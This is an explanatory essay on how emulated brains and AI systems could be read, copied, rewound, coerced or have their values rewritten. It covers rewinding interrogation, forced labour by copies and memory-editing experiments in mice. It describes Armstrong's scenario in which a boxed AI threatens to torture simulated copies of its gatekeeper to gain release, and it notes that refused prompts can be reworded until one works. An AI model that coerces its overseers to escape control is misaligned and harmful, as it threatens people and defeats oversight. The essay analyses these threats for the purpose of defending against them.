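# Tampering with the code and values of emulated and digital minds

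## What is a digital mind, and what can someone with access do to it?

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. It could be an emulation, which a laboratory would make by scanning a particular brain in fine detail and building a program that reproduces its workings. It could also be an AI system, which developers train by adjusting billions of numbers until a program behaves as they want. Either way, the whole mind consists of data on a computer, and whoever controls that computer (the host) may be able to read the data, change it or run it a second time. Tampering means changing a mind's code or data without proper authority.

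No human emulation exists. Work on the human brain remains at the proof-of-concept stage (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*), and nobody has uploaded even a fly (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). AI systems exist, but philosophers and scientists dispute whether any is conscious. The evidence on what an attacker could do to a digital mind therefore comes from ordinary computer security and philosophical argument.

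Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. They contrast this with a language model that has learned from someone's diary. That model could reproduce the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would contain the memory trace.

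Even a faithful emulation might feel nothing. Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, pointed out that consciousness follows from emulation only on a functionalist view, which holds that a mind depends on what its parts do and not on what they are made of. Kent added that a conscious emulation need not be the same person as the one whose brain was scanned. These doubts affect how much harm tampering does, and to whom, but not whether somebody altered the data.

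### The parts of a mind and the powers of an attacker

Suppose a firm has scanned the brain of a woman named Ruth, and her emulation runs in a hosting company's data centre. She works as a translator and talks to her brother by video on Sundays. Every night the hosting company saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of her state. An attacker could target any of five parts of her, each of which has a counterpart in an AI language model.

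| Part | In Ruth | In an AI language model |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The program that computes how neurons respond to signals | The program that applies the trained numbers to an input |
| Fixed parameters | Properties that experience leaves alone, such as cell types | The trained numbers, which developers usually freeze after training |
| Stored memories | Strengths of connections, which change as she learns | Saved notes and past conversations |
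| Current activity | Which neurons are firing now | The intermediate results behind the next word |
| Sensory input | Signals from a simulated body and its surroundings | Text, images and the results of web searches |

The divisions are rough. Much of what a language model knows is stored in its frozen numbers rather than in its notes. Ruth's values have no separate file and are presumably stored in the same connections as her memories.

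Christiano (2021), in *Secure homes for digital people*, a proposal for protecting such minds with cryptography, writes the running of a mind as a single step that the computer repeats:

(S[t+1], output[t]) = C(S[t], input[t])

Here C is the code and S[t] is the state at moment t, meaning all the data that determine what the mind is then. The computer uses the state and what the mind sees and hears to calculate the next state and what the mind says or does. The formula implies that an attacker has five powers.

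- Reading means learning S[t]. An employee looks up what Ruth remembers of her divorce.
- Editing means putting something else in place of S[t] or C. The employee deletes the memory, or makes her fonder of the company.
- Copying means starting the same state on another machine, so that a second Ruth goes to work without the first one knowing.
- Rewinding means going back to an earlier state and running it again with different input. Ruth refuses a request, the company reloads last night's checkpoint, and someone asks her again in other words.
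- Controlling the inputs means choosing input[t]. The brother on Sunday's video call could be a fake.

The formula also implies that Ruth cannot tell from the inside that she has been read or copied. Reading and copying change neither her state nor her input, so she goes on to think exactly what she would have thought anyway. Evidence of a copy can exist only outside her, in access logs, network traffic or electricity bills.

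A digital mind's size would give it little protection from tampering. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified model of a mouse neuron takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. At that rate, the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, which would fit on about a hundred large hard disks. A faithful emulation might need far more, but its state would still be stored as files.

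### Who holds which power

Attackers differ mainly in how they reach the mind. The table runs from the least access to the most.

| Attacker | Read | Edit | Copy | Rewind | Control inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A client who can only talk to Ruth | What she reveals | No | No | No | Own words only |
| A former employee with an old checkpoint | The old state | The old state | The old state | To that date | For the stolen copy |
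| A software administrator at the company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The company itself, in possession of the machines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The firm that scanned her and wrote the code | Before delivery, or through updates | Same | Same | Same | Same |

Even a client can harm Ruth. Talking to her changes her memories, as any conversation would, and a skilled manipulator may get her to reveal a lot. One reader commenting on *Secure homes for digital people* also warned that an attacker could train a model on her questions and answers and use it to predict her reactions. Like an imitation built from a diary, the model would be poor on anything she never talked about, but it might be good enough for rehearsing a fraud. And if a flaw in the chat software lets the client run commands on the server, the client gains an administrator's access.

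A former employee with a stolen checkpoint has no access to the Ruth who is running today. But they have every power in the table over the version of her saved in the checkpoint, and access to any passwords and confidences she knew when it was saved. Protections she acquires later do not apply to the stolen file.

The administrator and the company can do the same things to a digital mind, but the company is harder to stop. Colleagues may check the administrator's logs, and some hardware can reject an administrator's commands. The company owns the logs and the hardware, and its technicians can open the cases, attach instruments to the chips and cut the power. Commenters on *Secure homes for digital people* noted that a host can always pause or delete even a perfectly encrypted mind.

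The maker may have no access to the machine that now runs Ruth, but it could have changed her before she first woke, in which case there is no clean checkpoint to compare her with. She does at least have a life before the scan, and relatives who remember what she was like. An AI system has no such earlier self. Its developer gave it its values, and whether a later change to them counts as tampering depends on who has authority over them, which can't be settled by inspecting the data. A maker who also runs the mind's whole world has almost total power over it. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) quotes Schwitzgebel and Garza, who called this power "godlike" because such a person could adjust a mind's psychology directly, stage miracles and disasters around it, and change its past by returning to a save point.

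### What there is to protect

Security engineers distinguish between the properties an attacker can violate, and three matter here. Integrity means that nobody has changed the mind's code or state without authorization. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read that code or state. A single timeline guarantees that the mind runs forward once, with no rewinding and no copies it has not allowed.

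An attacker can break one of these without breaking the others. The employee who browses Ruth's memories violates her confidentiality but changes nothing. Rewinding her to last month's checkpoint is harder to detect than editing her, because the checkpoint is a genuine record and will pass a test for altered data. A host that feeds Ruth forged news breaks none of the three, because she changes her own beliefs through ordinary learning from false evidence.

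Most technical defences rely on a few tools from cryptography. One is the hash, a short fingerprint of data. A hash function turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and finding two files that share a hash should take an impractical amount of work. Suppose Ruth's brother notes the hash of her code and fixed parameters on her first day. If someone recomputes it a year later and gets the same string, those parts are unchanged. This doesn't work for her memories, which change every second and change their hash as they do. He also couldn't tell from a mismatch what had changed or whether it had hurt her, and a dishonest company could send him the old string while running something else. A commenter on *Secure homes for digital people* suggested that emulated people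 regularly post a hash of their state to a public ledger, so that a surplus of posts would reveal unwanted copies. The commenter acknowledged that this would miss exact duplicates, which would post identical hashes.

A secret key is a long random number that controls a cryptographic operation. In encryption, a program uses the key to turn readable data into apparent noise, and only someone with the key can turn it back. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, far too many to try one by one, so an attacker would do better to look for where the owner keeps it. A stored checkpoint can be protected by having the brother keep the key at home while the company stores only the encrypted data. Protecting Ruth while she is running is much harder, because an ordinary program works on decrypted data, so her readable state has to be in the company's machine as she thinks. She cannot keep the key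 secret by memorising it, because the company can read her memory too.

Digital signatures use a pair of keys, a private one that the signer guards and a public one for everybody else. To sign a document, the signer's program computes the document's hash and combines it with the private key to produce a number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the document, but nobody without the private key should be able to produce it. The brother could use signatures to check that an update to Ruth's software came from its maker, or that a checkpoint came from a device he trusts. But a valid signature on last month's state stays valid, so he can't use signatures alone to confirm that a checkpoint is the latest one. To defend against rewinding, he also needs something like a counter that nobody can turn back.

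### Can anyone secure the computers?

All of these tools require some machine that the attacker does not control. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argued that the safety of emulation as a technology depends heavily on the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. Emulations run on CPU cycles, the elementary steps of a processor. Eckersley and Sandberg judged emulation comparatively safe if owners can in practice keep control of their cycles, but more likely to destabilise world politics if cycles are easy to steal. A government that breaks into a million computers today gains the use of those computers, but with an emulation to run on them it would also gain a workforce.

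Eckersley and Sandberg's view of openness depends on the same condition. Open research, with free software that anyone may inspect and use, should make emulation safer if operators can keep their machines secure, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. Both defenders and attackers can read published code. Defenders probably gain more from it if the machines can be secured, since many people look for flaws, repairs last, and a stranger who knows exactly how Ruth's software works still cannot get at Ruth. But if the machines can't be secured, a thief who takes her checkpoint can run it with the published software. They saw some arguments that machines can be secured, and tentatively favoured open development.

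Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015* (2015) reports that Eckersley, then chief computer scientist of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sided with researchers who think secure systems need hardware rebuilt from the ground up. Computers leak information through their timing, power use and radio emissions. They also contain smaller computers whose designs date from the 1980s and 1990s, and nobody has rigorously re-engineered these against modern attacks. Eckersley's view is compatible with the view that computers can be secured, because they may be securable in principle but insecure in practice. But the case for openness then applies only with better hardware than Eckersley described.

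Timing also matters. Eckersley and Sandberg thought emulation would be safer if it came soon, because processors would still be slow enough to keep its effects gradual. Science-fiction enthusiasts discussing the paper in the forum thread *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* worried that capable non-human AI would come first and could easily hack emulations. They were guessing, but AI has come first.

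Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, considered the same insecurity from the emulation's perspective. Anybody with access to the system could erase or change an emulation's software, data and mental states. An emulation has no self-contained body, its survival depends on hardware it may not control, and someone could illicitly copy it without its knowledge. Sandberg wanted strict privacy protection for emulations, and legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, since it is in a sense their body. Encrypted simulation and tamper-resistant hardware might also help.

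Copying also complicates the idea of authority, which the definition of tampering depends on. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg asked whether a contract binds both copies of a person, what happens to a marriage, and whether every copy is guilty of what the original did. Consent raises the same problem. If the company runs two Ruths and only one agrees to have a painful memory removed, her agreement hardly covers the other, even though they share a signature and a past.

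Chomanski doubts that law and technology would be enough, because the people who write and enforce the protections are no more trustworthy than the people who run the machines. *Sims and Vulnerability* proposes competition instead. Emulations would earn money, pay rival agencies to protect them, and leave an agency or a country that treated them badly. This would give hosts a selfish reason to behave well. Competition works less well against copying than against neglect. When Ruth moves to a better host, the old one can keep last night's checkpoint, and neither she nor her new protectors could tell from her own state that it had.

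## What could an attacker gain by copying, rewinding or threatening a mind?

An attacker who can copy or rewind a digital mind could extract its secrets, force it to work without pay, or blackmail it and the people who care about it. The evidence about these attacks comes from arithmetic, economics, thought experiments and one short story.

### Interrogation by rewinding

Suppose Ruth knows the password to a client's archive, and an employee of the hosting company wants that password. The employee can read every number in her state but may not know which of her trillions of connections hold the password, so it may be easier to ask her. The employee saves a checkpoint, poses as the client and asks. If she refuses, the employee reloads the checkpoint and tries a different story. People do something similar on a small scale when a language model refuses a request and they reword it in a new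 chat.

If every attempt has the same probability p of success, and the attempts are independent, then all n attempts fail with probability (1-p)^n. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 - (1-p)^n

If a question works once in 1,000 tries, the chance that Ruth holds out 5,000 times in a row is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%. The employee therefore has about a 99.3% chance of getting the password.

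| Chance of success per try | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 5,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 4.9% |

At ten minutes a try, 5,000 tries would take about 35 days on one machine running Ruth at normal human speed. With a hundred copies started from the same checkpoint, the employee would finish in a little over eight hours.

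The formula can be badly wrong when the attempts are not independent. If Ruth's program contains no randomness, the same checkpoint and the same words always produce the same answer, so 5,000 identical attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. Varying the words helps, but every attempt still starts from the same Ruth, and none will work if she never knew the password. Suppose instead that one person in 1,000 would give in to almost any approach and the other 999 to none. The average chance per try is again 1 in 1,000, but 5,000 tries on a single person succeed with a probability of only about 0.1%.

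The formula can also understate the danger, because the attacker remembers the failures. If Ruth hesitates whenever someone mentions a deadline, the attacker will put one in the next story. The chance of success then rises with each attempt, and the chance of at least one success becomes 1 - (1-p₁)(1-p₂)...(1-pₙ), where each p is the chance that an attempt succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed.

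The employee must also recognise the right answer. If Ruth gives a false password in one try out of 100, then 5,000 tries produce about 50 false passwords and five true ones. The false ones hardly matter, since the employee can type in each password. The name of a confidential informant is harder to check, although the true name may still stand out if it comes up five times and each false name only once.

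Ruth can't learn from earlier attempts, because reloading the checkpoint replaces her whole state, including her memories of them. Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* describes a man in the same position. O'Leary is locked in the boot of his car overnight. He knows that he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, and that by two he will have forgotten the first time. When he wakes, he can't work out which time it is, because he remembers no earlier awakening in either case. Similarly, even if someone has warned Ruth about rewinding, she can't count the attempts or notice that the caller told a different story last time. Her only defence from the inside is to be someone who almost never gives in. To have an even chance of keeping the secret through 5,000 independent attempts, she would have to give in no more than about once in 7,200.

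Attackers could use the same cycle of trial and reset to look for ways to change her values. But resetting a mind can also protect secrets. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagined rival states enforcing a treaty by letting joint teams of emulated inspectors into their territory. If the inspectors regularly returned to a saved state, neither side would have to fear them carrying military secrets home.

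### Forced labour by copies

The standard illustration of forced labour by copies is "Lena" (2021), a story by qntm written as an encyclopedia article about the first brain scan that can run as a program. The scan is of a young man named Miguel Acevedo, who had been looking forward to the experiment, so it always wakes up cheerful and willing to help. Its users have found that it cooperates best if they lie to it about the date. They put it to work, and when it wears out they start a fresh copy, which doesn't know how many others there have been. Ruth's host has all the powers needed to do the same to her.

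In his non-fiction book *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson predicted an economy of copied workers ("em" is short for emulation). He expected employers to copy the most productive people in huge numbers, and many of the copies to exist for only a few hours to do one job.

Shulman explained that short-lived copies would be very useful because people's output varies greatly with tiredness, distraction and boredom, and stops when they sleep. An employer who regularly saved an emulation's state could find the moment when it worked best, start a copy from that moment for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. For a longer job, the employer could let one copy study the background material, save its state and start all the others from that state.

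Shulman mainly had in mind workers who would accept being deleted. In a survey of philosophers that Shulman cited, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Workers who think this way might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting a night of heavy drinking. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. Shulman called groups of such emulations superorganisms and expected them to outcompete workers who would rather escape than be deleted.

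A thief with Ruth's checkpoint can get a copy of her to work even if she holds no such view. If the copy believes that it is Tuesday morning and that the document on her desk is an ordinary job, she will translate it. The thief deletes the copy long before payday, when she would notice that her salary hadn't arrived.

The thief could also choose which version of Ruth to use. Shulman described testing copies for loyalty with psychological examinations, staged situations and direct observation of their software. An employer could then use only the state that passed, and replace each copy before experience changed its loyalties. Billions of copies of one approved state could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force. Hanson, replying in *Shulman On Superorgs*, read Shulman's paper as support for the idea that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. Even without such a takeover,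 a dictator would benefit from police officers who never come to doubt their orders.

Stealing emulated workers might not stay profitable. Suppose that the computing for one emulation costs $2 an hour and a translator's work sells for $50. The first thief to run Ruth makes $48 an hour on every copy. But if other people can run willing emulations, they will keep making more until the price of the work falls towards $2 and the thief's profit disappears. Shulman expected wages to fall this way under perfect competition, but also expected unusually strong incentives for piracy, because emulated labour would be a much larger share of business costs than any software is today. Forced labour would probably be most profitable early on, when the thief steals the computing as well, or for work that willing emulations refuse to do.

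Readers at Econlib (2016), an economics website, also argued about the value of such workers while debating slavery in Hanson's book. One called ems a bad deal because they would reproduce human greed, prejudice and laziness. This objection is stronger now that AI systems have arrived before emulations, because an employer who wants cheap mental work has an alternative to copying a person. Another reader thought it reasonable to treat the workers as conscious because, in the scenario under debate, owners discovered the workers' abilities by torturing them. That doesn't follow, because a faithful emulation would give in to torture as the original person would, whether or not it felt anything. Coercion could therefore be profitable even if there were no victim.

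### Blackmail by simulated suffering

The simplest way to blackmail Ruth is to read her memories and threaten to publish them. *The Perils and the Promises of Mind Uploading* (Prisco, 2012) discusses future crimes imagined by the science-fiction writer Nigel Seel, including those of a gang of memory blackmailers. Carrying out such a threat takes little effort, and the blackmailer can prove it is real by quoting a secret.

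Copying makes a stranger threat possible. In 2010 the researcher Stuart Armstrong described a conversation between a man called Dave and an AI sealed in a computer, which can communicate only by text. Dave can release it or walk away. The threat has four steps:

1. The AI says that unless Dave releases it, it will create several million conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years.
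2. It adds that every copy will start in the situation Dave was in five minutes ago and relive everything since, including this conversation.
3. The torture will begin only for copies who refuse to release it.
4. It asks Dave how sure he is that he is outside the computer.

The fourth step threatens Dave himself, even if he doesn't care what happens to his copies. If there are a million copies and one original, all with the same memories and hearing the same words, he might put the chance that he is the original at about one in a million. Nearly all of them risk torture by refusing. If they all reason this way, they all say yes, including the real Dave, and the AI goes free. Dave can't conclude that he is the original just because the AI spoke of making the copies later, since a copy reliving the conversation would hear the same words.

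Elga had already analysed a smaller version. Dr. Evil, safe in a base on the moon, is about to destroy the Earth when the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, tells him that it has created an exact duplicate of him in a replica of the base and will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think he is just as likely to be the duplicate as the original, and should therefore surrender.

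The argument for equal odds uses a coin. Researchers put a man called Al to sleep, toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, and duplicate him whichever way it lands. Al and the duplicate wake up unable to tell which of them they are. Elga makes three claims about what Al should then believe:

- The chance of heads is 10%.
- It would still be 10% if Al learned that he was the original.
- It would still be 10% if Al learned only that he was either the original after heads or the duplicate after tails.

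The second and third claims together imply that being the original after tails is as likely as being the duplicate after tails. Tails has a probability of 90%, so each of these has a probability of 45%. By the second claim, being the original after heads then has a probability of 5%, which leaves 5% for being the duplicate after heads. The total probability of being the original is 45% plus 5%, or 50%.

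Elga acknowledges that the third claim is controversial and defends it with a variant in which the researchers wake only one of the two, the original after heads or the duplicate after tails. Elga argues that whoever wakes up has learned nothing new about the coin, so the chance of heads should stay at 10%. An opponent could reply that the man who wakes up remembers being Al, should trust that memory, and should therefore conclude that the coin landed heads. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, rejects the whole principle of equal odds. Weatherson argues that such principles confuse risk, where one knows the odds, with uncertainty, where one doesn't, and tend to produce contradictions in some puzzling cases.

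Even if Elga is right, Dave is in a better position than Dr. Evil, because he has no reason to believe the AI. Elga's principle applies to people who are sure they have duplicates. Suppose Dave gives the AI's story a 1% chance of being true, however many copies it mentions. He should then put the chance that he is a copy at just under 1%. Under some rules of reasoning, he would treat a million possible Daves as evidence for the story and put the chance close to 100%. But a liar could then become more believable just by naming a bigger number, which is a good reason to distrust those rules here.

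Dave can also ask how the AI got hold of his mind, since a few lines of typed conversation don't contain enough information to copy a brain. Ruth doesn't have this reassurance, because her host has a complete checkpoint of her from last night and could already have started a thousand copies from it.

The copies would matter morally even if Ruth were certain that she was not one of them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "mind crime" for harm that an AI does to conscious beings inside its own computations. An AI might simulate people in detail to study their psychology, then delete them afterwards. It might also mistreat them to put pressure on someone outside. These acts wrong the simulated people only if the simulations are conscious, which an outsider may be unable to establish.

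### Would the blackmailer carry out the threat?

Once Dave has refused, the AI gains nothing directly by torturing anyone. Torture would use up computing power that it could use for its next escape attempt. In Armstrong's story, a million copies would suffer for a thousand years each, which adds up to a billion years of experience. Simulating all of it in one day would require running the equivalent of about 365 billion brains at normal speed. Dave can also switch the machine off, which would end any torture along with the AI.

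These points help Ruth much less. Her host could hurt one copy of her for an hour using only an hour of computing, and she has no switch. If the host plans to blackmail other people, it might also want a reputation for keeping its word.

But neither Ruth nor her brother can verify that any copy is suffering. He could demand to speak to one by video and ask it something only Ruth would know. A right answer would show that the blackmailer has access to her memories, but not how many copies there are or whether the distress on the screen is real. And if he pays, nobody can prove to him that the blackmailer has deleted every copy. A blackmailer who knows this may as well bluff, and victims who realise this have less reason to pay.

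A known policy of refusal could remove the incentive to threaten at all. Let q be the chance that the victim gives in, G the blackmailer's gain, c the cost of making the threat and k the cost of carrying it out. The expected profit is

qG - c - (1-q)k

If the target is certain not to pay (q = 0), the blackmailer can only lose money. But refusing almost every time may not be enough to deter blackmail. If the ransom is $100,000, and it costs $500 to make the threat and $2,000 to carry it out, blackmail is profitable on average once q exceeds about 2.5%, so a population in which 97 out of 100 people refuse would still be worth threatening.

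Many of the decision theorists and other readers who discussed Armstrong's scenario on the forum LessWrong recommended such a policy. Some relied on updateless decision theory, in which agents follow the policy they would have chosen before learning which situation they were in. Since Dave and his copies all reason alike, he is in effect choosing for all of them. If they all refuse, the real Dave shuts down the AI and nobody has a reason to threaten people like him this way.

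One proposed rule was to ignore threats but accept offers that benefit both sides. Its supporters had trouble distinguishing the two. Suppose someone is already torturing copies of Ruth and offers to stop for money. If they started in order to get the money, this is blackmail and under the rule she should refuse, but if they started because they enjoy it, the deal would leave both sides better off. A blackmailer could then try to learn to enjoy torture so that the demand would count as an offer. Some participants wanted to compare each offer with what would have happened if the two sides had left each other alone, but others doubted that this comparison deserved any special status.

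The blackmailer and the victim are also in a race to commit first. A blackmailer might resolve to punish every refusal, whatever policy the victim has adopted, and then the victim appears to be causing the harm. If each side commits without knowing that the other has, the threat fails and the torture happens anyway. Minds that care about suffering are at a disadvantage because an attacker needs only computing power to create something they find terrible.

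A human who claims they will never give in to threats may be bluffing, but the host can test Ruth's policy on copies of her. If she refuses every time, the host learns that threats are pointless. If she gives in once in 1,000 tries, the host can use rewinding to find the words that worked and say them to the Ruth who has access to the money. It might not need a threat, since a lie or sob story could work just as well.

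Another defence is for Dave to promise that, if he ever has enough computing power, he will create even more copies of himself in the same situation and reward the ones who refuse. If he accepts the reasoning about copies, he should then expect to be rewarded for refusing. But the promise is as hard to verify as the threat, and a blackmailer can always claim to have more copies.

### Attackers who want the suffering itself

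None of this deters someone who enjoys hurting copies of Ruth, because that person makes no demand she could refuse and doesn't need to convince her of anything. Prisco cites Richard K. Morgan's novels, in which the worst fate is for a sadist to get hold of a bootleg copy of someone's mind and torture it indefinitely.

Another LessWrong discussion was about how to prevent the torture of emulations. One side expected such torture to become common, since people already abuse children, spouses, prisoners and animals they know are conscious. An abuser with a desktop computer would be unlikely to get caught, and could tell themselves that the victim was not human. The other side agreed that emulation would make torture easier and more frequent, but expected education and law to keep it within limits, as they do with cruelty to animals.

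The legal proposals ranged from ordinary policing to an association whose members would submit to surprise inspections of their computers. The association would expel anyone who mistreated emulations and use force to keep non-members from acquiring the technology. Critics compared this to searching homes at random for signs of child abuse, which no free society accepts. Police can enter a house if they have grounds for suspicion, but a computer running a tortured mind may give no outward sign. The most drastic proposal was to have a benevolent AI supervise every computer. That would give one system power over everybody, and the victims of any flaw in it would have no other authority to turn to.

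The technical proposals were to make emulations impossible to copy, or to give them a hidden internal control that shuts out coercion, so that a captor could do nothing worse than delete them. Prisco wanted strong encryption, a remote location-finder and a self-erase function for stolen copies. The location-finder and self-erase function would be weak protection, because neither could work until someone ran the stolen file, and a careful thief would first disconnect the computer from the network and make a spare copy. Protecting existing people also would not stop an attacker from building vulnerable minds from scratch.

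Social remedies are meant to change potential attackers' attitudes. Some participants hoped to teach people, before the technology arrives, that a program can be a person. Others hoped people would choose to make themselves more empathetic. But the people who most need that change are the least likely to volunteer, and well-meaning people might fear that it would make them easy to exploit.

Every form of enforcement also needs a definition of torture. Some people would choose to live through painful or frightening simulations, so an inspector would have to check that their consent was real. The inspector might also be unable to tell whether an unfamiliar program produces suffering without running it.

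## How precisely could the values of an emulated brain or an AI be rewritten?

Threats and lies rely on the values a mind already has. A host that can write to Ruth's state could instead try to change her values so that she would gladly hand over the client's password. Experiments on mice and language models suggest that changing a value is fairly easy, but changing only that value is much harder. The experiments so far have not changed anything nearly as subtle as a loyalty.

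### Crude and precise tampering

Crude tampering takes almost no understanding of the brain. The host could delete connections at random, which would act like a brain injury. If the emulation includes receptors, the host could simulate a drug by making every receptor of one type respond more strongly. It could also keep the neurons for pleasure or pain switched on whatever Ruth does, or surround her with false news and fake callers. Any of these would change her behaviour, and some might make her obedient for a few hours. But if she were in constant pain, her work as a translator would suffer, and her brother would soon ask what was wrong.

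A precise edit would change one value and leave the rest alone. Suppose the company wants Ruth to take its side whenever its interests conflict with a client's. After a precise edit, she would still love her brother, translate well, keep other people's secrets and disapprove of theft. Precision therefore depends on both how much the edit changes the target value and how much it changes everything else. An edit that made her betray clients by making her indifferent to everyone would change the target value as intended, but it would also do terrible damage to her other values, including her love for her brother.

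### What a brain scan records

An attacker editing an emulation directly would have to work with what the scan had recorded. Laboratories make the most detailed maps by staining a dead brain with heavy metals, cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photographing each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a list of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses.

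Mineault notes that the list doesn't give the exact strength of a synapse, the delay in crossing it or the electrical properties of the neurons on either side. Electron microscopes also reveal little about the molecules that help determine these properties. Modellers fill the gaps with guesses. In one fly simulation that Mineault describes, they gave every neuron the same threshold and timing, and scaled all the connections by a single number found by trial and error. The simulation still produced simple behaviours, but there is no reason to expect it to reproduce an individual fly's habits.

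*A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the largest complete wiring map so far, which covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Hobbyists soon used it in demonstrations that played video games, though Mineault found that most of these didn't run a full loop from the senses to movement. That year a start-up, Eon Systems, said it had connected an emulation of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a simulated body. It planned to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

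Human brains are much further off. The largest piece anyone has mapped down to its synapses is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. No one has recorded the individual spikes of more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, even a worm's.

Scanning errors could alter a mind before anyone tampered with it. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, note that if the software misses synapses, the emulation may have lost or distorted memories. If Ruth woke up slightly less attached to her brother than before, the cause could be a scanning error rather than tampering.

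Even a perfect scan of Ruth's brain would contain no entry for her loyalty to her clients. The scan would record each synapse as a set of numbers describing how one cell affects another, but the same synapse probably takes part in many memories and habits, and its effect at any moment depends on which other cells are active. Her loyalty is a pattern in how a vast number of synapses act together when a client's interests are at stake. AI developers already have this problem, even with complete data. They have the exact value of every number in a language model and can record all its activity, but they can't look up where the model stores a value such as loyalty.

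### Writing memories in animals

Neuroscientists have nevertheless changed what particular memories mean to a mouse, without reading any synapses. They let the brain itself mark the right cells.

Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, used mice whose recently active neurons would produce a light-sensitive protein. An antibiotic in the food blocked this labelling, so the experimenters could choose when it happened by changing the diet. The experiment had three steps:

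1. A mouse explored box A without the antibiotic. The cells that became active in its dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, became light-sensitive.
2. The next day, back on the antibiotic, the mouse received foot shocks in box B while light from an optical fibre reactivated the cells from box A.
3. The experimenters returned the mouse to box A, where nothing bad had ever happened to it, and also tried it in an unfamiliar box C.

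The mice froze in fear in box A but not in box C. The first comparison used eight mice with the light-sensitive protein and six without it. A second comparison used 11 treated mice and two control groups of 12 and nine, and it gave the same result even though the mice already knew box C.

The procedure failed in CA1, another part of the hippocampus. In the dentate gyrus, the sets of cells activated by two different boxes overlapped by only about 1%, compared with 30% in CA1. Ramirez and colleagues suggested that CA1 may rely more on when cells fire than on which ones do, in which case activating the right cells at the wrong times wouldn't recreate the memory. As a side effect of the false memory, treated mice were less afraid of box B, where they really had received shocks, than mice that got the shocks without the light.

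In *Bidirectional switch of the valence associated with a hippocampal contextual memory engram* (2014), Redondo, Kim and colleagues reversed the emotional charge of existing memories. They labelled cells in male mice during either foot shocks or two hours with a female. Two days later the mice avoided places where light reactivated the shock cells and sought out places where it reactivated the reward cells. The experimenters then reactivated the shock cells while those mice spent 12 minutes with two females, and the reward cells while the other mice received shocks. Two days after that, the light had the opposite effect in each group. Mice from the shock group also froze less in the box where they had first been shocked, although they hadn't been back there since.

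The reversal worked for cells in the dentate gyrus but not in the amygdala, which is important in fear and reward. The review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* explains that the amygdala has separate populations of cells for good and bad experiences, with different genetic markers. The dentate gyrus works more like an index, and its entry for a place can point to either population. An attacker would therefore need to know which parts of a brain accept new associations, or find out by trial and error.

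In *Memory formation in the absence of experience*, Vetere, Tran and colleagues (2019) created memories in mice without using any real events. They stimulated a cluster of nerve endings that responds to a particular smell while also stimulating pathways that carry either reward or aversion. The mice later sought or avoided the real smell, though they had never encountered it before. The memory formed only if the two kinds of stimulation came together, and like a natural memory, it depended on the amygdala.

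Birdsong is more complicated to write. Young zebra finches learn to sing from an adult tutor. *Learning-Related Neuronal Activation in the Zebra Finch Song System Nucleus HVC* describes experiments in which young birds copied the tutor poorly if researchers damaged or switched off NIf, the main area that passes sound to a song area called HVC. Zhao and colleagues (2019) activated the connection from NIf to HVC with light in young finches instead of letting them hear a tutor. The length of the light pulses influenced the length of the elements in the birds' adult songs, so the experimenters had written the timing of a song but not a whole melody.

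Even a forgotten memory may be editable. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, researchers labelled the cells that encoded 17-day-old mice's memory of a box, which mice normally forget as they grow up. When the mice were 63 days old, the researchers reactivated those cells while shocking the mice in a different box, and the mice then froze in the first box. Fears can also be weakened. *Reactivating hippocampal-mediated memories during reconsolidation to disrupt fear* found that reactivating a pleasant memory while a mouse recalled a frightening one made it less afraid.

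Ruth's host could do all this without surgery or genetic engineering. It could record which of her neurons fire when she talks about a rival company, then reactivate them while simulating pain. But the animal experiments produced only simple responses, such as fear of a box or liking for a smell, rather than something as complex as loyalty to an employer unless it breaks the law. The experimenters also tested their mice in only a few boxes and chambers, so they could have missed other changes. Researchers can look for such changes more easily in language models, by asking them questions.

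### Three ways to change a language model

The most common method of rewriting an AI's values is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples. For each example, a program calculates which way to adjust every trainable number to make the desired answer more likely, then makes a small adjustment. The attacker has to specify only the behaviour, not which numbers to change.

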